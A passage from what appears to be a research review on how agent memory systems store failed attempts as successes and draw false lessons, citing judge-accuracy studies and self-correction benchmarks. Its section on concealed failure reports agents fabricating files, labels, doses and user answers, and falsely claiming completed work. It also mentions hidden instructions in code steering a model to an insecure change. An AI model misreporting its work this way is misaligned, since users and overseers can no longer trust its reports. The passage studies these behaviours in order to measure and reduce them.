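The bug-finding prompt narrowed the gap for every model. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful changes and 12 points on failed ones, so the prompt lowered its estimates without helping it tell the two apart. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction to GPT's ordinary estimates worked better than the prompt. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failures suggest that these two models found some real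 bugs, but neither model's difference was statistically significant. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

Programming agents can normally run code, but the reviewing agents could not. The results therefore show how a model judges a change from reading alone, and they may overstate the errors of an agent that also tests its work.

### How judges compare with experts

Memory systems for web tasks usually take their success labels from a judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 web episodes by agents using four models, on tasks ranging from online shopping to office software. Six experts decided whether each episode had succeeded. A second expert labelled a sample of the episodes and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, so even a good judge can be expected to disagree with the experts sometimes.

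The study measured the precision and recall of 12 judges. Precision is the share of episodes labelled as successes that really succeeded, so contamination is 100% minus precision. Recall is the same as sensitivity. Precision ranged from 52.5% to 69.8%, and recall from 71.5% to 89.8%. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, recognized 83% of the successes, but 30% of the episodes it passed had failed.

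Errors this large change how capable an agent appears. According to the experts, an agent using Qwen2.5-VL completed 33% of its WebArena tasks, while the GPT-4o judge marked 53% as completed. The judge's precision was 95% on simple tasks in office software but 63% on longer tasks in the same software.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) provides the closest comparison with newer judges. It used 292 episodes from the same collection, 32% of which had succeeded. When language models were asked for a probability of success and the threshold was set at 50%, their precision was 77% to 89%, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. A memory using these labels would contain fewer false successes, but the system would treat a third or more of the agent's real successes as failures. In a system like ReasoningBank, which also learns from failures, those episodes would produce mistaken warnings.

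Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 episodes of agents using phone apps. Thirty combinations of judging method and model agreed with the human labels on 76% to 91% of the episodes. On one subset, judges using GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both right 88.8% of the time but made opposite mistakes. Only 6% of the episodes that GPT-5.2 passed were failures, compared with 20% for Qwen, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

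*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested judges on long computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers created failures by swapping the instructions. For example, a recording might show someone drawing a pentagon when the instruction asked for a triangle. The judges had to spot these near misses rather than the loops and crashes that make many real failures obvious. On a subset chosen for its difficulty, the best judge, GPT-5.5 working through the Codex coding tool, accepted 72% of the recordings that matched their instructions and rejected 90% of those that didn't. On the easier tasks, these two rates averaged 93%.

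In *CXBench* (2026), an expert and a GPT-5.6 Sol judge reviewed 120 customer-service episodes to decide whether the agent had followed the required procedure, not whether it had completed the task. The judge agreed with the expert 88% of the time, but the expert failed 10 of the 33 episodes that the judge passed.

The table expresses these results in the terms of the contamination formula. The leniency figures for the web and phone tasks are calculated from the other published numbers, assuming for GPT-4o that 32% of the episodes succeeded.

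| Judge | Episodes | Sensitivity | Leniency | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Web tasks | 83% | about 17% | 30% |
| Newer models | Web tasks | 35–65% | at most 9% | 11–23% |
| GPT-5.2 | Phone tasks (subset) | 76% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Phone tasks (subset) | 94% | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long computer tasks (hard subset) | 72% | 10% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long computer tasks (hard subset) | 77% | 25% | 30% |
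| GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer-service procedure | 85% | 11% | 30% |

Newer judges can be much stricter than those of 2025, but they often reject more good work. Even a strict judge can let failures into an agent's memory as successes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 11% of the failures in *CXBench*, but 93 of the 120 episodes were failures, so those it passed made up a large share of its success labels.

### Labels inside a working memory

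The judges in these comparisons labelled fixed collections of episodes. Hajimiri and colleagues instead checked the labels that memory systems produced while running, with the agent's own model as the judge. They ran AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank on WebArena and compared each label with the result from the benchmark's checker. Their analysis covers three WebArena sites: a shop, the shop's administration panel and a Reddit-style forum.

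ReasoningBank reports the share of tasks labelled as successes that had failed and the share labelled as failures that had succeeded. These shares and the number of tasks under each label give the judge's approximate sensitivity and leniency. AWM reports the share of occasions on which the system wrote workflows from a failed attempt.

| Model and site | ReasoningBank: sensitivity | ReasoningBank: leniency | ReasoningBank: contamination | AWM: workflows written from failures |
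|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shop | 55% | 48% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, forum | 54% | 15% | 30.2% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, administration | 56% | 39% | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, shop | 55% | 29% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, forum | 35% | 14% | 60.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, administration | 52% | 25% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

On the shopping tasks, the Gemini judge passed 55% of the successes and 48% of the failures. About 53% of its labels were correct, which is little better than chance and well below the range in which Ouyang and colleagues found ReasoningBank to be robust.

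GPT-5.4 mini was a stricter judge than Gemini on the shopping tasks but produced a more contaminated memory. It failed about 74% of the tasks, compared with 56% for Gemini, so it had more failures to mislabel as successes. On the forum tasks, it labelled only about 20 attempts per run as successes, and about 12 of those had failed.

AWM's figures count how many times it wrote workflows, not the workflows in its final library. With Gemini on the shopping tasks, it wrote workflows about 106 times per run but kept only 37 after removing duplicates. Because AWM removes workflows based on similarity, not correctness, the share from failed attempts could be higher or lower in the final library.

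For ASI, Hajimiri and colleagues measured how often the system stored a function that had just failed in its re-run. On the forum, this happened in 18% of re-runs with Gemini and 23% with GPT-5.4 mini. In the administration panel, it happened in 6% with Gemini and 21% with GPT-5.4 mini. These rates are lower than those on the shopping tasks described earlier. They cannot be compared with the contamination figures because they measure failures of functions, not of whole tasks.

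Experts in *AgentRewardBench* found that the rule-based checkers of web benchmarks often reject valid work, so some of the apparent false successes were probably real. A strict checker cannot easily explain the opposite error, however. When ReasoningBank used Gemini on the shopping tasks, 41% of the attempts it labelled as failures had passed the check.

### Whether wrong labels explain the weak results

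The many wrong labels are a possible but unproven explanation for the result described earlier, in which Gemini 3 Flash did better with no memory and 15 steps per task than with any of the three memory systems. The other two models showed the same pattern. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed 32.7% of the WebArena tasks without memory and 24.6% to 29.0% with the memory systems. With Qwen 3.6-27B, it completed 42.1% without memory and 37.0% to 40.2% with the memory systems. On a set of office-software tasks, the agent without memory tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%.

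The extra steps explain much of the gap. When Gemini had no memory and only 10 steps, the same limit as the memory systems, it averaged about 41.4%, slightly above ASI and about 2 points above the other two. With an equal number of steps, memory slightly lowered Gemini's average.

The results for individual sites do not establish whether wrong labels caused that loss. AWM's results are consistent with that explanation. Compared with the 10-step agent without memory, AWM gained 2 points on the forum, where only 11% of its workflow writing used failed attempts, and lost almost 5 points on the shopping tasks, where half did. Hajimiri and colleagues also suggest that cleaner labels may have helped AWM on the forum. But ReasoningBank showed the opposite pattern, losing 5 points on the forum, where its labels were cleanest, and scoring about the same as the agent without memory on the other two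 sites. This comparison is less direct because ReasoningBank's runs also used different code, different prompts and a higher temperature.

Retrieved advice can also distract an agent even when it is correct. In one example, the agent had to list a shop's five best-selling products. ReasoningBank retrieved advice about handling ties. The agent concentrated on breaking ties and got the fourth and fifth products wrong. The agent without memory read the same report and listed all five correctly. More accurate labels might not have prevented this error, because advice about ties could be sound for another task.

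To measure the harm from wrong labels, researchers would need to run the same memory system twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the checker's, and keep everything else the same. None of the runs in this study used the checker's labels.

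## Why failed attempts are taken for successes

The agent or the judge can honestly mistake a failed attempt for a success. The agent may also report success after seeing clear signs that it had failed.

### Checking against the same misreading

Suppose a shop manager asks how many orders came in last month. The agent counts the orders from the past 30 days, but the manager meant the previous calendar month. If the agent checks its answer by counting again, it gets the same wrong number. A judge that interprets "last month" the same way will mark the answer correct.

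Agents that write their own tests have the same problem, because they base the code and the tests on the same reading of the task. In Reflexion, about half of the wrong solutions to the MBPP programming problems passed the agent's own tests. Misreading the task probably explains only some of these cases, since a test can also miss an ordinary bug.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often check their answers. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined these checks in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new information. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. A check that repeats the original reasoning will usually repeat any mistake in it.

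### Missing evidence and confident messages

Even when the judge understands the task, the record may lack the fact needed to tell whether the agent succeeded, such as the size of a pair of running shoes. In customer service, that fact is often in the company's database. Advani describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database showed neither the update nor the refund.

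A judge without access to the database may rely on the agent's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of Advani's judges rated episodes with confident phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than episodes in which the agent admitted failure. A judge should mark down an agent that admits failure, but it is more likely to miss a failure when the agent doesn't admit it. An agent's written reasoning can also sway a judge.

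The agent's confident wording explains only part of the judges' errors. Without the agent's closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated false successes from real ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.64 instead of 0.58. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests and the tools' output, the model scored 0.61. The judges could still see the tools' output, and the full task specification barely helped them, as described earlier, so they apparently failed to use some of the evidence they had.

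### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may also lack the knowledge it needs to recognize its mistake. An agent that wrongly assumes a shop's prices include tax will report an incorrect total and find no error when it checks its work.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. This left open whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated the two explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer, it has the knowledge and isn't using it.

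Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is the share of this ability that the model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, it has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its success rate. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial arithmetic to multi-step mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed to correct their errors.

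Tsui had inserted these errors, and many were easy to spot. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When a model saw its own errors again in a user's message, it caught only 4% to 11% of them. It may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had the knowledge and not used it. Showing an agent's work to the same model again may therefore help much less with natural mistakes than the 64.5% figure suggests.

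Reasoning models are much better than other models at recovering from an error while they are still working on an answer. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small or even negative. After an error in its own answer, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have reached it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections these models write after their first candidate answer. Most confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, partly because many first answers were already right.

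Longer reasoning can also rationalize a false claim. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in Advani's study, it reasoned about why the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

### Favouring their own work

A model might also judge its own work too generously. This is hard to test because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply have written better answers. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models rate the same work in different parts of a conversation.

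In one experiment, models wrote changes to real software and rated how correct the changes were. They gave the rating in the same response as the change, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the change appeared in a user's message. The new conversation was the neutral version. The software's tests showed which changes worked.

The neutral ratings separated working changes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 with the follow-up question and to 0.89 when the model rated the change in the same response. Ratings rose most for broken changes, the kind of error that creates false successes. When a different model rated the code in these two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone does not explain the drop.

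In one setting, instructions hidden in the code had led a model to write an insecure change, and the model was five times as likely to approve the change when the conversation presented it as the model's own. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this effect. But telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the change made little difference to its rating, typically less than half a point out of ten.

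In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that such a statement can affect judgments when quality is a matter of taste. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as characters and settings, from a list of 200, and then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. Because the elements were already written, the judges could not recognize a model by its writing style.

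Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections. This analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. But judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed this pattern. The results may differ from Khullar and colleagues' because a software change either works or fails, which leaves less room for a label to influence the rating, but Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with correct answers.

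Results from other comparisons without labels are mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

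*K-Bench* (2026) is closer to the situation in agent memory, because its judges scored agents' attempts at real scientific requests. Two of the judges also competed as agents. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the other judges' ratings of the work, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own attempts an extra 0.83 points, roughly twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 gave its own attempts only an extra 0.11. Self-preference evidently varies by model, so a developer would need to measure it for the judge in use.

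How a memory system obtains its success labels probably matters too. An agent that declares success at the end of an episode is rating work from its own conversation, as in the formats where Khullar and colleagues found bias. ReasoningBank's judge reads the record in a separate call, which should avoid much of this bias, but a separate call doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also worked separately from the agent, and on harder software tasks they could barely tell good changes from bad ones.

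### Reporting success after a visible failure

In the cases so far, the agent either had no clear sign of failure or did not recognize one. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) tested what agents do when the failure is obvious. The study gave agents based on 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie, and a GPT-5 judge checked whether they told the user about the problem.

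| Obstacle | Average share of tasks in which the agent concealed the problem | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | 76% | 55–90% |
| The requested file is unreadable, but a similar one is available | 54% | 3–90% |
| The agent has no download tool | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file to download does not exist | 61% | 0–83% |

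When the requested file did not exist, agents wrote a fake version and presented it as the download in 45% of tasks on average. An agent that said or hinted that its file was a substitute counted as honest.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 477 versions of AppWorld tasks. Each version put some pressure on the agent, such as a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a message from someone claiming authority. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared the agent's reports with its actions and the tools' output. Of the episodes with a clear verdict, it found misleading reports in 0% for Claude Opus 5, 2% for GPT-6 Astra, 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but told the user that it had deleted all the requested emails. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the nine models tested,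 so its own rate of 16% comes from judging itself.

Misleading reports also occur in ordinary use. Researchers who used Claude Opus 5 to review about 8,600 real coding sessions in 2026 found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. Overselling meant leading the user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence showed. To count as severe, a case had to involve blatant conduct or serious consequences, and the instructions excluded honest mistakes. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty replies, and the agent invented an answer for each and saved it as the user's decision. The 1.8% is a share of all sessions, including successful ones, so it cannot be compared with the shares of failures reported earlier.

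### Why agents conceal failure

Small changes to a task can affect whether an agent admits failure. Guo and colleagues gave agents tasks with a broken reading tool or an unhelpful file. When they removed requirements to answer in a set format, such as choosing one of several options, the rate at which agents concealed the failure fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2 and from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5. A set format may leave no obvious place to say that the task is impossible.

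Telling the three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still concealed 25% to 50% of failures. The conference slides by Guo and colleagues describe another test, in which the agent had a tool for reporting failure. Concealment fell from 93% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 98% to 88% when the agent had no download tool.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible because it teaches models to give answers that look helpful and complete. Tool errors often appear as brief messages, with no penalty for ignoring them. The study did not test this explanation by training models, but an example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a reward could favour a false report. A user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The label file was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another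 wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. This second agent got the higher task-completion score. Using that score as a reward in training would reinforce the fabrication.

Tsui provides more direct evidence that training affects self-correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the example answers that developers use to train models. The typical answer contained none in five common collections without reasoning, but 30 and 170 in two collections of reasoning examples. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. This is evidence that training on polished examples can leave a model less likely to correct itself, but it does not show that such training causes false reports.

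Training may also reduce concealment, though not for every kind of failure. Whenever the file to download did not exist, GPT-5 disclosed this, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's specific measures against deception. But it still concealed the broken reading tool in 63% of tasks.

### What shows that an agent knew

A false report alone does not show that the agent knew it had failed, but the order of events provides some evidence. Zhang and colleagues' judge treats a tool's result as known to the agent only from the next step onward, so an error that appears after a report cannot make that report dishonest. If the error appears before the report, the agent had the information but may have overlooked or misread it.

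An agent's words and actions can both be strong evidence that it noticed a failure. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent searched a file for the dose of a drug and printed "Dose found: None", then gave the user a specific dose. An agent that writes a replacement for an unreadable file and gives it the original filename is responding to the failure, so it almost certainly noticed it.

Studies of deception do not always require evidence that the agent knew it was misleading users. Zhang and colleagues distinguish false claims from evasive wording and from leaving out a known problem. They require proof that the agent knew of the problem for the last two, but not for false claims, which made up about 83% of the cases they classified. Some of those false claims may have been honest errors, so the 25% rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not necessarily the rate at which it knowingly misled users.

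Researchers have also looked for signs of deception inside models. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model read records of agents' episodes. The classifier flagged 57% of the Gemini episodes with false claims, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns. It may help find suspicious reports, but it cannot show what Gemini knew, because the activity came from a different model reading the record afterwards.

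A memory system that infers the outcome from the agent's remarks, as Fang and colleagues' does when it has no evaluation report, can store both an error, such as a miscounted month, and a misreport, such as a fabricated return label, as successes. The difference still matters to anyone who later looks for the mistake, because the record of the fabricated label still contains the message that the original was unreadable, while the record of the miscounted month may contain nothing that looks wrong.

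## Drawing the wrong lesson from an attempt

Even when the success label is correct, a model can draw a false lesson from the attempt. Suppose the running shoes order fails because the shop's payment service goes down for a minute. The label "failure" is correct, but the lesson "never pay by card" would be false. Researchers have found such errors after failures and successes, and even when the model had correct solutions to learn from.

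### Blaming the wrong thing for a failure

On ALFWorld's household tasks, Reflexion gets its success or failure labels from the simulation, so the agent is right when it concludes that it has failed. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined the reflections it wrote after failing, using published logs in which GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks. The agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection on 50 of these tasks.

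To find agents that had stopped learning, Dixit and colleagues measured how often the reflections repeated themselves:

repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

Two reflections count as near-copies if a text comparison rates their similarity at 0.85 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four nearly copy earlier ones, its repetition rate is 3/4, or 0.75. The rate was at least 0.5 on 16 of the 50 tasks.

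The agent wrote 121 reflections on these 16 tasks, and none named the object the task required. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task appeared at the start of every attempt, so the agent could have noticed the mistake.

Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that reports only success or failure, without showing which step went wrong. In the Reflexion logs for WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflections became repetitive on 55 of 67 tasks. They did so on only 4 of 23 HumanEval programming problems, where a failed test shows which input gave the wrong result. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and specific feedback did not always help. On one programming problem, the agent wrote the same diagnosis nine times without identifying the input that made its code loop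 forever.

To fix this, Dixit and colleagues had a program extract from the record any actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent kept repeating. The model then had to explain these failures and write a new plan. On the 16 tasks, the share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, one more than with no memory. The extra task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and seeing which action had failed led the agent to look for another lamp.

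The 86% is partly due to the new prompt, which restates the task and tells the model to name the exact objects. Checking whether a reflection names the right object also tests only part of its diagnosis. With ordinary Reflexion, GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only 2 of the 16 tasks.

Dixit and colleagues' starting claim, that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, is also doubtful. Their table lists how many trials each task took to solve, from 2 to 14, and 12 of the 16 figures are ten or lower. The figures average 7.6, which matches the solving time given elsewhere in the paper. If the figures are right, the agent with the remedy failed on 10 tasks that the original agent had solved within ten trials.

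The reruns may therefore have differed from the original runs in an important way. For example, the task numbers in the old logs may not have matched the files from which Dixit and colleagues took the object names. This would make reflections about the right object appear to be about the wrong one, and would explain how an agent with a seemingly misleading memory went on to solve the tasks. Comparing the reflections with the task descriptions in the logs would show whether this happened.

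Only two tasks provide evidence that the reflections did harm. When Dixit and colleagues erased the memory before every attempt, the agent solved each of these in one trial, compared with seven and eight trials in the original logs. It failed the other 14 tasks even without memory, so those failures do not show that memory was at fault. If the reruns used different tasks from the original runs, the two successes are not evidence of harm either.

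### Taking chance for a cause

Newer models can also draw a wrong lesson from a real failure. In Nakayashiki's October 2026 experiment, described earlier, the better tool failed by chance, and the lesson drawn from that failure led fresh sessions of 11 models to choose the worse tool for the next job 11.6% of the time.

In every session of this comparison, the model saw the same log of both tools' past runs and the same report of the last failure. Only the note in memory differed. In the control sessions, the model chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time when the note was irrelevant, and equally rarely when the note was a lesson it had written after the better tool succeeded. So neither the reported failure nor the mere presence of a lesson was enough to make the model avoid the better tool.

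The lesson from the failure also had little effect by itself. When the agent learned that the last run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time after reading the same lesson. Nakayashiki did not test a note that described the failure again without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

The models varied widely around the average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The last two columns give the results with two changes to the lesson-writing prompt.

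| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson from the failure | Lesson, with one prompt for all outcomes | Lesson, with a reminder to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
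| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so a model could do well either by writing better lessons or by using them more carefully. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures but never chose that tool. In one lesson, it wrote that a tool as reliable as the one it had used would still fail in about one run in eight, and it advised the agent to keep using it.

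Reasonable advice can mislead when an agent applies it outside the situation it was written for. After a backup failed by chance, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that advised switching to the other backup tool immediately, within the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to its first choice in a new run and picked a tool that had worked in 196 of 365 past runs over one that had worked in 309.

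In half of the scenarios, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson increased choices of the worse tool by about 4 percentage points in those scenarios and by 18 points in the others. Only the smaller increase clearly reflects errors, because a recent failure may be a real warning when the log has no such note.

The wording of the prompt probably contributes. Nakayashiki used lightly adapted versions of ReasoningBank's lesson-writing prompts. After a failure, the model must consider why the attempt failed and how to prevent a repeat, which suggests that something needs to change. A reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the average rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one prompt for both successes and failures, with permission to say that nothing needs to change, reduced it to 3.1%. However, all the failures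 in the experiment were due to chance, so it is unclear whether these prompts would also suppress a useful warning about a broken tool.

Nakayashiki also tested a note that simply ordered the agent to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 ignored this order in all 1,024 tests, but after a chance failure it followed its own lessons and chose the worse tool 12.5% of the time. A developer who tests an agent's memory only with suspicious instructions could therefore miss this problem.

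Lucky successes had almost no effect on later tool choices. When an agent had picked the worse tool and it happened to work, agents that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% after an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a slight effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 scenarios after reading the lesson and in none after the irrelevant note.

Lucky successes could still be harmful despite this result. In these sessions, the log showed that the other tool was better, which made one lucky run easy to discount. A deployed agent often has no such log, so a single success may be its only evidence about a method.

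### Right answers from unsupported methods

An agent can also get the right answer without doing the work that would justify it. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that attempts each task eight times and compares the attempts before writing a lesson. In an earlier version of the system, an agent working on WebArena's copy of GitLab, a code-sharing site, had to find which repositories a user had contributed to that had more than 100 stars. None did, so the correct answer was "N/A".

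The model that wrote the lesson had access to this correct answer. Its lesson was to answer "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold, which is correct but doesn't explain how to check whether any repository does. The system then retrieved the lesson for three related tasks whose correct answers named repositories. The agent answered "N/A" to all three and failed all eight attempts at each.

Song and colleagues later made two changes. They stopped the system from using lucky successes as examples of good attempts, and they hid the field with the correct answer from the model that wrote the lessons. The new lesson told the agent to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks, and at a fourth. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show which change helped,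 because they made both together. They also report no results without memory for this case, so it is unclear how many of the failures the old lesson caused.

Song and colleagues had a judge model review 7,937 attempts that WebArena's checker had accepted, to find out how often agents succeed for the wrong reasons. The judge was given the record of each attempt and the correct answer, and it flagged 412 attempts (5%) as lucky. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 accepted attempts, half of them flagged. They reached a clear, shared verdict on 94 of the flagged attempts and agreed with the judge on 86 of those.

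Not all of these attempts are true successes with a bad method. In 192 of the 412, the expected answer included "N/A" and the agent gave no answer. In one, the agent looked at a list of projects, noted that it still had to check the user's activity, and stopped. The checker accepted the empty reply. A careful person would probably call this a failure, so part of the error is in the checker's label. A system that learns from every accepted attempt would still treat it as an example to follow.

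When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with WebArena's plain success and failure labels, the agent's success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the website. The drop was largest on the map site, which had the most cases with "N/A" or similar answers. The agent therefore did better when it also had an assessment of how an attempt succeeded. But removing the judge also removed its explanations of failed attempts, which may account for much of the drop. A deployed agent could not use exactly this judge, because the judge relies on the correct answer and the official result.

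Comparing attempts may help a model to identify what mattered. The benefit of Hippo's lessons depended on how the attempts behind them had turned out:

| Attempts behind the lesson | Later tasks that used such lessons | Average gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 183 | 3.3 points |
| Most failed | 140 | 13.0 points |
| Half failed | 24 | 55.8 points |
| Most succeeded | 124 | 23.0 points |

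When all eight attempts fail, the model has no working method to compare them with, which could explain the small gain in the first row. But tasks the agent fails eight times are also harder, and similar later tasks probably are too. The largest gain is the least certain because it comes from only 24 tasks.

### Storing failed steps as good practice

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and let them learn only from the attempts that failed again. The agents updated their memory in one of three ways. ReasoningBank added pieces of advice, SkillOpt edited a document of instructions, and Evo-Harness revised a set of general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task.

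Three annotators compared a selection of these updates with the failed attempts that led to them. They looked for four types of error, and an update could contain several. The table gives the range across benchmarks and, for Qwen3.5-27B, across the three systems. GPT-5.6 Sol used only Evo-Harness.

| Error | Example | Updates with the error, Qwen3.5-27B | Updates with the error, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
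| Crediting steps that contributed to the failure | Recommending a search that used up the agent's steps | 28–44% | 20–32% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Not noticing that the agent was on the wrong category page of a shop | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Dropping conditions or adding certainty | Turning advice to go back before another search into a rule to go back from every results page | 24–35% | 20–26% |
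| Giving harmful instructions | Telling the agent to hand over to a person after three failed explanations, even if it could still try repairs | 33–43% | 23–27% |

Misattribution (the second row) was the most common error in simulated customer service, where it affected 39% to 53% of updates. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made fewer errors than Qwen with the same system, but in customer service it credited harmful steps in 32% of updates, compared with 28% for Qwen.

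In one ALFWorld task, a failed step became a recommendation. The agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps going through ten drawers and then found the statue on the first shelf. It didn't pick the statue up, and looked for the lamp until it ran out of steps. The stored lesson described the agent as having "successfully located the target statue" by searching every drawer and then every shelf in order. Its advice to future agents was to finish one type of container before starting on another, which would waste the same steps again.

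Zhao and colleagues hid the official results from the agents, so these examples don't clearly show agents drawing false lessons from correct labels. The model that wrote about the statue may have believed that the attempt had succeeded. Revealing the results, along with details of what the agent had missed, improved performance on new tasks, but less than letting agents learn from successful attempts did. A correct label and some explanation of the failure therefore solved only part of the problem.

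The rates probably overstate how often agents make these errors in ordinary use, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that were especially hard for each model and excluded successes from the memory. A system that also learns from successes would have working examples to compare with its failures.

Removing the false lessons did not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct and tested five combinations of model, system and benchmark. In all five, the agents became somewhat better at the tasks the lessons came from, but in four they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons, and sometimes did worse. Many of the correct lessons were tied to details of the original task.

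### Losing the conditions of a lesson

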